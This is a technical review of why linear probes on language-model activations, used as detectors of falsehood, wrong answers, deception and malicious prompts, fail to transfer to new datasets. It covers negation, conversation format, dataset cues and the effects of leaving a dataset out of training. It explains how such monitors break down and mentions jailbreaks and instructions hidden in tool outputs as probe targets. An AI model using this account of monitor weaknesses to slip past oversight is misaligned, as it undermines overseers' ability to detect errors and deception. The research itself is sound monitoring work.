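# Why probing classifiers fail on new datasets, and attempts to make them transfer

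## Probes and how their transfer is measured

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that takes a neural network's internal activations as input and predicts some property of the text the network is reading or writing. The network stays frozen. With large language models, the property is often something a developer wants to know but can't easily tell from the output, such as whether a statement is false, an answer is wrong, a reply is deceptive or a prompt is malicious. Probes need little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. They often do very well on new examples from their training dataset but much worse on another dataset meant to test the same property. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on one popular question set. It got 82% of unseen examples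 from that set right but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%.

The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted a linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks and compared these classifiers to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, traces the idea to 2015 work that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones.

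### What a probe reads, and where its labels come from

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token position has a vector of numbers called its activation. Qwen 2.5 7B, the main model in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025), has 28 layers, and each activation has 3,584 coordinates. Training a probe requires choosing a layer and a position. The last token is the usual choice because by then the model has processed the whole text. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used the activation at the full stop that ends a statement. They chose it after swapping activations between a run on a true statement and a run on a false one, and finding that swaps around the end of the statement changed the model's true-or-false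 answer. When they used the last word instead, the activations sometimes clustered by that word, so statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether or not they were true.

The best layer and token position vary with the dataset. For OPT-6.7b, a 32-layer model, Azaria and Mitchell got their best results from the 20th layer on statements they had written themselves and from the 28th on sentences the model had generated. They had no good explanation for the difference. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, moved the reading point of a malicious-prompt probe from the end of the user's message to the last token before the model's reply. Accuracy rose from 43% to 65% on one dataset but fell from 71% to 29% on another. The layer and position are therefore part of the fit, and a clean test has to fix them without looking at the test dataset. *LUMOS* (2026) picks the layer with the best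 score on a separate development set. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which tests truth probes on altered versions of familiar statements, picks the layer on the original versions and keeps it for the altered ones.

Datasets differ in how their labels are produced and in what the labels mean. Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, mostly by filling sentence templates with values from tables. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and replacing the 1 with the number from another element's row makes it false. Azizian and colleagues had the model answer questions and used a language model to judge each answer against a reference, so their labels record whether the model was right. Liu and colleagues supplied the answers to the questions themselves, and when a dataset had no wrong answers, they mostly asked GPT-4 to write convincing ones.

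Labelling deception takes an extra step, because a false reply may be an honest mistake. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) points out that a model trained on web text will have learnt many facts that contradict a given conspiracy theory, but that someone can still prompt or fine-tune it to argue for the theory. Researchers who need deceptive replies can use a similar setup and label each reply by the instruction behind it.

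Marks and Tegmark limit "truth" to factual statements and explicitly exclude correct question-answering. When a probe is trained on their statements and tested on the answers in Azizian and colleagues' datasets, the property being tested therefore changes slightly along with the dataset, and some of any drop in performance may come from the difference in definition.

### Fitting the direction

A linear probe consists of a weight vector $w$, the probe direction, and an offset $b$. Its score for an activation $h$ is the projection $w^\top h$, and it predicts the positive class where $w^\top h + b > 0$. The commonest way to find $w$ and $b$ is logistic regression, which in the form that Azizian and colleagues use minimises

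$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top h_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. An example well on the correct side of the boundary adds almost nothing to the sum, and one on the wrong side adds an amount that grows with its distance. The last term, the L2 penalty, keeps the weights small. It has real work to do here. With 3,584 coordinates and a few hundred training examples, some hyperplane will nearly always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random, and without the penalty the weights would then grow without limit. A perfect score on the training examples is accordingly worth very little.

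The strength of the penalty differs between studies. Azizian and colleagues tune it by cross-validation inside the training data. Fomin uses the default from a standard software library. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), another study of malicious-prompt probes, rescales the activations to a common spread and then applies a penalty ten times stronger than that default.

The mass-mean probe needs no optimisation at all. Marks and Tegmark take the average activation $\mu^+$ of the true statements and the average $\mu^-$ of the false ones, and set

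$$w=\mu^+-\mu^-.$$

Marks and Tegmark argue for using the difference between the class averages as the probe direction. Suppose that truth lies along one direction in activation space and that an unrelated feature, which varies from statement to statement, lies along another direction not quite at right angles to it. Logistic regression will tilt its boundary to cancel the interference from the unrelated feature. This helps on the training dataset, but the tilted direction is no longer the best estimate of the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark therefore use the plain difference of averages, $\mu^+-\mu^-$, on other datasets. For test examples from the training distribution, they restore the tilt by using $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+-\mu^-)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, and they prove that logistic regression finds the same direction when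 data is unlimited and both classes have equal covariance.

### Ranking and thresholds

Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of positives correctly flagged against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank negatives above positives. Bianco, Boente and Pardo-Fernández (2024) note this equivalence between area and probability in *ROC curve analysis for functional markers*, a statistics paper about medical diagnosis, and calculate the area for Gaussian data.

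Suppose that the activations of the positive class follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu^+$, those of the negative class one with mean $\mu^-$, and that both have covariance matrix $S$. Let $d=\mu^+-\mu^-$. A score is a weighted sum of coordinates, so it too is Gaussian in each class, with mean $w^\top\mu^+$ or $w^\top\mu^-$ and variance $w^\top S w$. Now draw one example from each class independently and subtract the negative's score from the positive's. The variances of independent quantities add, so the difference has mean $w^\top d$ and variance $2w^\top S w$. The AUROC is the probability that this difference exceeds zero:

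$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\left(\frac{w^\top d}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top S w}}\right),$$

with $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The offset $b$ has dropped out, and so has the length of $w$. Only the direction counts. The best direction is $S^{-1}d$, which is Marks and Tegmark's corrected probe again. For a single coordinate with unit variance, a case that *Evaluating the role of correlation among markers in prediction models* (2026) writes out, class means one standard deviation apart give an AUROC of 0.76, two give 0.92 and three give 0.98.

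The formula is useful for transfer because $w$ comes from the training dataset while $d$ and $S$ belong to the test dataset. In a toy case with two coordinates of unit variance, the first carries truth and the second carries sentence length. True statements happen to be longer in the training dataset, so $d=(2,2)$, and the mass-mean probe $w=(2,2)$ has an AUROC of $\Phi(2)=0.98$. In a new dataset, length is unrelated to truth and $d=(2,0)$. The same probe now gets $\Phi(1)=0.84$, although a probe fitted to the new dataset would reach 0.92. If lengths also vary more in the new dataset, so that the second coordinate has variance 4, the old probe falls to 0.74. If true statements are instead shorter, so that $d=(2,-2)$, the old probe is at chance. The formula is only approximate for real activations, which are not Gaussian and rarely have identical covariance in the two classes (with unequal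 covariances, their sum replaces $2S$). It still distinguishes two reasons a probe's AUROC can fall, which are that the class means move closer together along $w$ or that the scores spread out.

A probe can also fail on a new dataset when its AUROC hasn't changed. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a monitor needs a threshold, which depends on their values too. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with unit variance, with a mean of 0 for negatives and 3 for positives. The AUROC is 0.98, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the negatives and 75% of the positives. If every score in a new dataset is higher by 1, perhaps because its texts are longer, the AUROC stays the same but the monitor flags 9% of the negatives. If every score is lower by 1 instead, it flags almost none of the negatives but only 37% of the positives.

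Azaria and Mitchell had this problem with sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated. Their classifier, a small neural network rather than a linear probe, read the 28th layer and had an AUROC of 0.76, but its accuracy was only 64% at a threshold of 0.5. They used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold, which averaged about 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. In the Gaussian model, an AUROC of 0.76 allows an accuracy of at most about 69%, so the new threshold seems to have recovered all the accuracy that a change of threshold could. A modest number of labelled examples is enough to correct a shifted threshold, but changing the threshold cannot fix a classifier that no longer ranks true sentences above false ones.

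Studies that report only accuracy do not separate the two losses. Marks and Tegmark avoid part of the problem by subtracting the mean activation from their data. Subtracting each dataset's own mean removes a uniform shift between datasets if the classes occur in similar proportions and a batch of the new data is available to average over.

### Three ways to test the same probe

Belinkov observed in 2021 that a probe's score depends as much on the probing dataset as on the model, and that hardly anyone had studied how the dataset's size or composition affects the score. Much of the disagreement about whether probes work arises because studies use three different test designs.

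A random split divides one dataset into training and test examples; Marks and Tegmark use 80% for training and 20% for testing. Such a test is in-distribution because the test examples, though new, come from the same source as the training examples. Cross-validation, which repeats the split until every example has been in a test set, is also in-distribution, as are the official test sets that come with many datasets. A test is out-of-distribution when its data come from a source that supplied no training examples.

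A transfer matrix does this for every pair. The researcher trains one probe on each dataset and tests it on all of them, so the diagonal holds the in-distribution scores. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, the researcher trains a probe on all datasets except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. This is closer to how a developer would build a monitor. For datasets $D_1,\dots,D_K$, Fomin defines the score for dataset $i$ as the metric, on $D_i$, of a classifier trained on all the others. The table below illustrates these designs with invented AUROCs for four invented datasets.

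| Training data | Tested on city facts | Tested on trivia answers | Tested on arithmetic answers | Tested on role-played lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City facts | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Arithmetic answers | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Role-played lies | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| All except the test dataset | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

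A paper that reported only random splits would give the diagonal average of 0.98 and could reasonably call the problem solved. The city-facts probe scores 0.99 on its own dataset but averages 0.65 on the other three. Leave-one-dataset-out averages 0.72, and nearly all of its advantage over chance comes from city facts and trivia, because training on either one improves results on the other. The gap in Fomin's real data is smaller but similar, with an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.997 on official test sets, against 0.912 when the test dataset is left out of training.

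The diagonal scores, from probes trained and tested on the same dataset, are still needed as a ceiling. If a probe trained on arithmetic answers reaches 0.96 on them, the information is there in linear form and the other probes failed to detect it. If it reached only 0.60, we could conclude nothing from the other probes' failure. Averages over the rest of the matrix are less trustworthy because they depend on which datasets are included. Adding a second set of city facts raises both the off-diagonal average and the leave-one-dataset-out average, even though the probes are no better. Fomin merged two password-extraction datasets for a similar reason, since both used identical system prompts. Researchers can also leave out every dataset for a task. Liu and colleagues compare a "cross-domain" test, where training includes other datasets for the same task, with a "cross-task" test, where it includes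 none.

A dataset with only one class has no AUROC of its own. Six of the 17 datasets in Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test contain only malicious prompts, and five contain only benign ones, so Fomin also reports one AUROC over the pooled predictions from all the held-out datasets. *Prompted to Discriminate* scores each benchmark's malicious prompts against a shared pool of benign ones. Pooling makes the AUROC sensitive to threshold shifts between datasets. If one dataset's scores are all higher than another's, the pooled AUROC can fall even when the ranking within each dataset is perfect.

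How far a test dataset is from the training data matters as much as the design. The mildest change is usually in topic. Azaria and Mitchell, for example, train on five of their six subjects and test on the sixth, with similar sentence patterns throughout. Marks and Tegmark change the format, keeping the facts but altering the wording, for instance by inserting "not" or joining two statements with "and". Liu and colleagues change the task, testing a probe on summaries and sentence completions after training it on other kinds of tasks. Azizian and colleagues include arithmetic problems of different difficulty, from the simple SVAMP set and the harder GSM8K. Fomin also tests a change in the type of behaviour by leaving out one category of attack at a time.

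Most pairs of datasets differ in several of these respects at once. GSM8K problems are longer and harder than SVAMP problems, so a drop in probe performance between them cannot be attributed to difficulty alone. Comparing statements with their negated copies comes much closer to isolating one change, but the probability that a model assigns to a statement also changes with the wording. Marks and Tegmark found that this probability had a correlation of 0.85 with truth for plain city statements and −0.63 for negated ones.

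## How well truth and error probes carry over to new tasks

Early tests, which changed the topic but kept to simple statements, gave encouraging results. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier correctly labelled between 60% and 80% of the statements on topics left out of its training, whereas showing the language model a few examples and asking it directly never gave more than 56%. The classifier was very ordinary, with three small hidden layers trained in five passes over the examples and no tuning, according to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), which revisits the method.

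Marks and Tegmark got much better transfer from cleaner sentences and larger models. They trained probes on Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using very narrow datasets. One dataset contained only statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on it correctly labelled more than 95% of statements about what Spanish words mean, with all three fitting methods. Transfer was weaker in the 7B model, whose activations for number comparisons clustered by surface details such as the presence of "eighty".

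A probe could separate true from false statements on a new dataset by tracking how probable the text is, so Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish vocabulary dataset, where probability and truth have a correlation of 0.95. They did worse than chance on some datasets where the two are negatively correlated, such as negated statements. Truth probes in the 70B model often transferred to negated statements, so they must track something besides probability.

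### Negation

Marks and Tegmark improved the average score on other datasets by adding "not" versions of their city statements to the training set, though most of the gain came on one other set of negated sentences. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones also helped, even though neither kind looks much like the remaining test sets.

Their explanation involves a second feature, such as how closely two things are associated. Paris is associated with France whether or not the sentence contains "not", so association predicts truth in plain statements and falsehood in negated ones. Suppose one coordinate represents truth and another represents association, both with unit variance, and the class means differ by $d=(1,2)$ on plain statements. By the Gaussian formula for AUROC, a mass-mean probe trained on those statements scores 0.94 on them. On negated statements $d=(1,-2)$, and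 the same probe scores 0.17, far worse than guessing. Training on the two sets pooled cancels the association component and gives a probe along $(1,0)$, which scores 0.76 on both.

The pooled probe is worse on plain statements than the probe it replaces. The drop is smaller in real data. *How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) is an online report on 18 datasets by a researcher writing as mishajw. In a comment under it, one of the two researchers who wrote *The Geometry of Truth* said that, in the 13B model, training on negated statements mostly helped with other negated statements and usually made transfer to plain ones slightly worse.

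*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) made negation a test case. Levinstein and Herrmann re-examined Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and an unsupervised method. The classifier, trained on plain statements, failed on negated versions of those statements. They argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models had beliefs.

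In reply, *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) proposed that activations contain a general truth direction and a second direction whose sign flips when the sentence contains "not". Its classifier reached 94% accuracy on simple statements. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) inferred instead that weaker models have no consistent truth direction, and that a simple probe is enough where a model does have one. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements and tested them on the negated versions, separately for each of six topics, in eight Llama models. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and its chat version. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. The kind of probe made almost no difference from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards.

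The trend with model size is clear, but a probe counted as successful in this test if its AUROC was merely above 0.5, whereas all four probes reached 1.0 on plain statements about animals in Llama-3.1-8B. The inference about the cause is even weaker. If four kinds of probe fail alike, the form of the classifier is probably not the cause, but all four were trained on the same plain statements, which could also explain the shared failure. In the toy example, the truth coordinate is identical in both datasets and the probe still scores 0.17, because training on plain statements alone does not penalise the use of association.

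How well a truth probe transfers also depends on the layer it is trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on plain city statements was nearly perfect on new ones. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0, meaning it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same statements transferred well. At layer 7, the direction that flips with "not" accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the general direction accounted for the larger share.

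*Truth is Universal* took its measurements at layer 12, and Bao and colleagues used layers 12 and 13 in their two 8B models. Some of the failures they attribute to the model might therefore disappear a few layers later. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions separating true from false city statements were opposite for plain and negated statements in early layers, at right angles in later layers, and shared in still later ones.

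### From supplied statements to the model's own answers

All of these experiments use statements that researchers wrote. A developer is more likely to want to know whether an answer the model has just produced is wrong. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested this with two Mistral and two Llama 3 models on ten datasets, including trivia, arithmetic, film-review sentiment and common-sense puzzles about pronouns. The models answered freely, and each answer was labelled right or wrong.

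Their probes worked well within a single dataset, especially when they read the activation at the words that answer the question, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7b-instruct, reading at those words instead of at the last token raised the AUROC on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 0.71 to 0.85. The AUROC reached 0.92 on both Winobias, one of the pronoun sets, and the arithmetic set.

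Orgad and colleagues then tested the probes across datasets. Most scores were above 0.5, in line with the partial transfer that earlier studies had reported, but they were generally little better than those of a detector that uses only the model's output. This detector needs no training. It takes the lowest score the model gave to any token in the answer itself and treats a low value as a sign of error. Its AUROC is 0.75 on TriviaQA with Mistral-7b-instruct.

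A probe that detects errors on one task may transfer to another only because it reads the model's confidence. A model is often less confident when it's wrong, and its activations carry that confidence because it computes its output from them. A probe that had learnt to read only confidence would therefore transfer to every task where low confidence goes with error. Suppose that a probe trained on film reviews scores 0.72 on TriviaQA, where chance is 0.5. This doesn't establish that the model marks errors in reviews and trivia in the same way, because we would expect the same score from a probe that reads only confidence. A developer could do slightly better without a probe, by looking at the model's output.

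The subtraction doesn't prove that transferred probes detect confidence. Two detectors can both score 0.75 but be wrong about different answers, so that combining them would help. A better test would compare right and wrong answers that the model gave with equal confidence, since a probe that still ranked those correctly would have to be using something other than confidence. The baseline is also much weaker on some datasets. On Winobias, it scores only 0.53 for Mistral-7b-instruct, while a probe trained on that dataset scores 0.92. A transferred probe therefore has plenty of room to beat the baseline there, and one that doesn't has failed to transfer.

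Two choices in the experiment raised the measured transfer. For each test dataset, Orgad and colleagues used the layer and token that worked best on that dataset, which a developer facing a new task could not know. They also reported $\max(\text{AUROC},\,1-\text{AUROC})$, so a probe that ranked answers backwards with an AUROC of 0.3 counted as 0.7. This is reasonable for testing whether two tasks share a direction up to its sign, but a monitor using that probe would flag the correct answers.

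Some transfer remained after the subtraction, mostly between tasks that need similar skills. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, the multi-step questions of HotpotQA and a set about film roles, which all rely on recalled facts. They also transferred among two pronoun datasets and one on whether a sentence follows from another. Orgad and colleagues could not explain why probes transferred from TriviaQA to arithmetic but not in the other direction. They concluded that models have many skill-specific signals of truth. Azizian and colleagues came to a similar view in 2025 after measuring transfer among seven tasks.

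Bao and colleagues found better transfer to question answering. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained only on simple statements transferred to TriviaQA and to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. On MMLU they generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset should do best, so the MMLU probes were probably poorly fitted. They were trained on about 4,000 question-answer pairs, fewer than the 4,096 coordinates in each activation.

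Bao and colleagues also used a probe to filter the model's answers to TriviaQA. Of all the sampled answers, 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of all the sampled answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct, which means it kept 93% of the correct answers but rejected only 35% of the wrong ones. This is useful, but a filter based on the model's output confidence might do as well.

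The model's confidence is a strong alternative explanation for a probe's success when the text is the model's own answer, but it can't explain the transfer to negated statements that Marks and Tegmark found. Their result is therefore compatible with Orgad and colleagues' result on answers.

### Conversation format

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, tested whether linear probes transfer when the facts stay the same but the text around them changes. They turned 5,202 true and false statements into short conversations ending with an assistant making the statement, and tested probes in two 8B models, Llama 3 and Ministral. Probes trained on bare statements transferred well to these conversations. Transfer was very poor when small talk followed the statement, and training on a short conversation instead of bare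 statements did not help.

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens wrote these replies themselves and call any falsehood a lie, so the results do not apply to deliberate deception. They do isolate one kind of failure unusually well. The two researchers centred the activations separately for every format and topic, so the probes did not need a new threshold. The activations of the longer conversations also shrank to a small region when projected onto the plane that best described the short ones, so the gap between true and false along the old direction had probably narrowed. The last token of a conversation about something else may simply carry little information about an earlier statement. Ending with a fixed request to consider whether the conversation contained a lie restored much of the transfer, and even a request to count letters helped somewhat.

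Text in front of a statement can have a similar effect. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple city facts, the directions of probes trained on the two versions were almost at right angles. Probes trained on the bare version lost accuracy sharply at some layers when tested on the other. An existing probe may therefore fail after a developer adds a sentence to a prompt template.

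### Difficulty

Tests of how probes handle harder tasks usually change the subject matter as well as the difficulty. Poulis and colleagues avoided this by building harder tasks from the same knowledge. Their easiest factual statements place a city in a country, and the next ones negate such a statement or join two with "and". The hard ones require counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A separate series of arithmetic tasks increases from one operation to three.

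At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on plain city statements carried over to negated and joined ones but not to counting over five cities. A probe trained on a closer task, lists of two cities, still scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The information was therefore there in linear form, but the two-city probe missed most of it. The two-city task may be poor preparation because it doesn't require counting. To judge whether exactly two of two cities are in France, the model only has to check two separate facts.

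In arithmetic, a probe trained on problems with one operation lost much of its accuracy on problems with two, and more on problems with three. A probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. These results are harder to interpret because, with one of the prompts, even a probe trained on three-operation problems scored only 0.59 on new examples of the same kind, so there was almost no signal for another probe to detect.

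Surprisingly, the single-operation probe transferred very well to city facts, with an average AUROC of 0.96, and 1.0 when the model was asked for an assessment. A probe trained on sums like "37 + 15 = 52" could therefore classify statements like "Paris is in France" as true or false, but not slightly longer sums. Similarity of subject is evidently a poor predictor of transfer. Poulis and colleagues think that truth directions fail when a model has to compute and store intermediate results. They acknowledge that the harder statements are also longer, and they didn't test a model above 9 billion parameters.

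### Language and dataset

Translation changes nearly every token while leaving the questions the same. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) used 772 questions from TruthfulQA, which collects questions that invite common misconceptions, an Arabic translation of them, and HalluScore, a separate set of Arabic questions. GPT-4o judged the answers of six models. The detector is a small neural network whose inputs are statistics of the output probabilities and measures of how much the model's internal state and attention change from layer to layer. Because it is not a linear probe, the results are indirect evidence about probes. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models.

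| Training data | Tested on English TruthfulQA | Tested on Arabic TruthfulQA | Tested on HalluScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| English TruthfulQA | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| HalluScore | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

On average, scores fell more when the language changed than when the dataset changed within Arabic, but the results varied widely between models. For Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the detector trained on English scored 0.78 in Arabic, level with one trained on Arabic. For Silma, a model optimised for Arabic, detectors scored 0.43 when transferred in one direction between the languages and 0.44 in the other. Alansari and colleagues had rescaled the features of each language separately to the same distribution, so differences in overall scale don't explain the failure to transfer in Silma.

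The HalluScore column is weaker evidence than the others. Phi-4-mini's reported F1 score there, which combines precision and recall, is exactly what a detector that flags every answer would get if 9 of the 206 test answers were correct. With only nine correct answers, the standard error of an AUROC near chance would be about 0.10. Training on Arabic TruthfulQA instead of HalluScore raised Phi-4-mini's AUROC on HalluScore from 0.57 to 0.72, but the rise could be luck.

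### Eighteen datasets, and the choice of yardstick

The broadest favourable result comes from *How well do truth probes generalise?*, in which mishajw trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, using eight fitting methods, 18 datasets and ten layers, and tested each probe on every dataset. The datasets came from three earlier papers and ranged from city locations to product reviews and science exams. mishajw scored the probes by "recovered accuracy", a probe's accuracy on a dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80%. The best, a mass-mean probe trained to recognise the category of an encyclopaedia entry, recovered 92.8% on average.

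This is evidence of shared structure. If every dataset had its own unrelated direction, we would not expect a mass-mean probe trained on 400 questions about categories to work on number comparisons. The report also tested the probes on TruthfulQA, where the likely-sounding answer is often false, and found that 94.6% of those above the 80% mark measured something more than likelihood. Many of them still did worse on TruthfulQA than prompting the model.

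Recovered accuracy makes transfer look better than it is, however, because it doesn't subtract chance. If the best probe trained on a two-answer dataset is 99% accurate, guessing recovers 51%. If the best is only 62.5% accurate, guessing recovers 80%, which reaches the mark. When a reader raised this problem in the comments, mishajw replied that the best accuracies had "seemed sensible", but the report gives only one of them, 99.3% for a set of city statements. The probes also had an easier task than a monitor would have. For most datasets, mishajw only checked whether a probe scored the right answer to a question higher than a wrong one. This needs no threshold, and anything the two answers share, such as topic or much of their length, cancels out.

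Whether a probe appears to transfer can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose a probe scores 0.74 on a new task, measured by either AUROC or accuracy on pairs of answers. That is well above chance, which is 0.5 for both measures, but below the 0.90 of a probe trained on that task and slightly below the 0.75 of output confidence.

| Yardstick | Calculation | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Better than chance, as in Bao and colleagues' negation test | 0.74 > 0.50 | The probe transfers |
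| Share of the target score, as in *How well do truth probes generalise?* | 0.74 / 0.90 = 82% | The probe passes the 80% mark |
| Share of the target score above chance | 0.24 / 0.40 = 60% | The probe loses two-fifths of its signal |
| Gain over output confidence, as in Orgad and colleagues' test | 0.74 − 0.75 = −0.01 | The probe adds nothing |

The first row is about whether two tasks share any signal, and so about how models represent truth. A developer deciding whether to deploy a probe needs the last row, if the model's output probabilities are available. Much of the apparent conflict between optimistic and pessimistic papers comes from mistaking an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the other.

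The rest comes from the datasets. Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial statements that their models were very likely to understand, while Orgad and colleagues chose tasks that need different skills. In the 18-dataset report, the datasets clustered by the paper they came from, and each paper had its own style of prompt, so an average over all pairs includes many pairs that share a format. Orgad and colleagues' ten datasets give 90 ordered pairs of different training and test sets, of which only 12 are within the factual-recall group or the common-sense group. If they had tested only the six datasets in those two groups, 12 of the 30 pairs would have been within a group, and the average transfer would very likely have looked much better. Liu and colleagues' probe did badly partly because it was trained only on TruthfulQA, which few other question sets resemble.

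## Dataset cues that a probe can learn instead of the concept

A probe's score on its own dataset does not show which feature it has learnt. If all the true statements in a dataset come from an encyclopaedia and all the false ones from a forum, a probe can separate them by style alone and still score well on held-out examples from the same dataset. Style is then a dataset cue, a feature that predicts the label only because of how someone assembled the dataset.

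### A worked example

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, each with independent Gaussian noise of unit variance. The truth coordinate averages +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The cue coordinate averages +3 for encyclopaedia text and −3 for forum text. In the training dataset the cue always agrees with the label, so the class averages differ by $d=(2,6)$ and the mass-mean probe points along $(1,3)$. Given unlimited data, Fisher's linear discriminant would find the same direction, because the noise is equal in both coordinates. By the Gaussian formula, the probe's AUROC on the training distribution is

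$$\Phi\left(\frac{1\cdot 2+3\cdot 6}{\sqrt{2\,(1^2+3^2)}}\right)=\Phi(4.47)\approx 1.00.$$

If a new dataset comes entirely from the encyclopaedia, the cue is constant, $d$ is $(2,0)$, and the same probe has an AUROC of $\Phi(2/\sqrt{20})=0.67$. The probe still gives the cue coordinate three times the weight of the truth coordinate, but the cue coordinate now adds only noise. If the true statements come from the forum and the false ones from the encyclopaedia, $d$ is $(2,-6)$ and the AUROC is close to 0. The table also includes a dataset in which half of each class comes from each source.

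| Probe direction | Cue agrees with label | Cue constant | Cue unrelated to label | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, (1, 3) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Truth only, (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Cue only, (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The activation contains enough information for a probe to score 0.92 everywhere, but a researcher who chose between these probes by cross-validation would reject the truth-only probe, since it is the worst of the three on the training dataset. An imperfect cue can cause the same problem. If the cue agrees with the label in a share $p$ of the training examples, the class averages differ by $6(2p-1)$ along the cue coordinate, which is more than the difference of 2 along the truth coordinate whenever $p$ is above two-thirds.

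A probe's AUROC can fall to 0.67 even if it has not learned a cue. The truth-only probe would also score 0.67 on a dataset whose true and false statements were only 0.63 apart along the truth coordinate, perhaps because the model had learned little about the subject. A fresh probe trained on the new dataset would reach 0.92 if a cue had caused the fall, but only 0.67 if the statements were poorly separated. An AUROC far below 0.5 is stronger evidence of a cue. A probe that has merely lost its signal moves towards 0.5, so one that ranks examples backwards must be using something whose relation to the label has reversed.

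### Dataset identity as a cue

Combining many datasets doesn't necessarily remove cues, because the dataset a prompt comes from can itself be a cue. Fomin assembled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training), instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs, and attempts to extract a password. The benign ones come mostly from office emails and general collections of instructions. Since most of the datasets contain only one class, a probe that recognises an office email from the Enron collection can classify it as benign without detecting whether it contains an attack.

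Fomin's dataset sizes and class shares imply that a classifier using only each prompt's source dataset would label about 90% of the benchmark correctly by always guessing that dataset's more common class. Scoring each prompt by its dataset's share of malicious prompts would give an AUROC of about 0.97. The near-perfect cross-validation scores below should therefore be compared with 0.97 as well as with 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing.

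| Model | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC leaving one dataset out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Results on individual datasets differ widely from the averages. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the password dataset falls from 99.5% on its official test set to 79.4% when the whole dataset is left out of training, while accuracy on another dataset falls by only 1.2 points. Accuracy is 91% on AdvBench and 43% on HarmBench when each is left out, although both contain direct harmful requests. The losses also vary between models. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B detects 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of instructions hidden in tool outputs, while the probe for Qwen-3.5-2B detects none.

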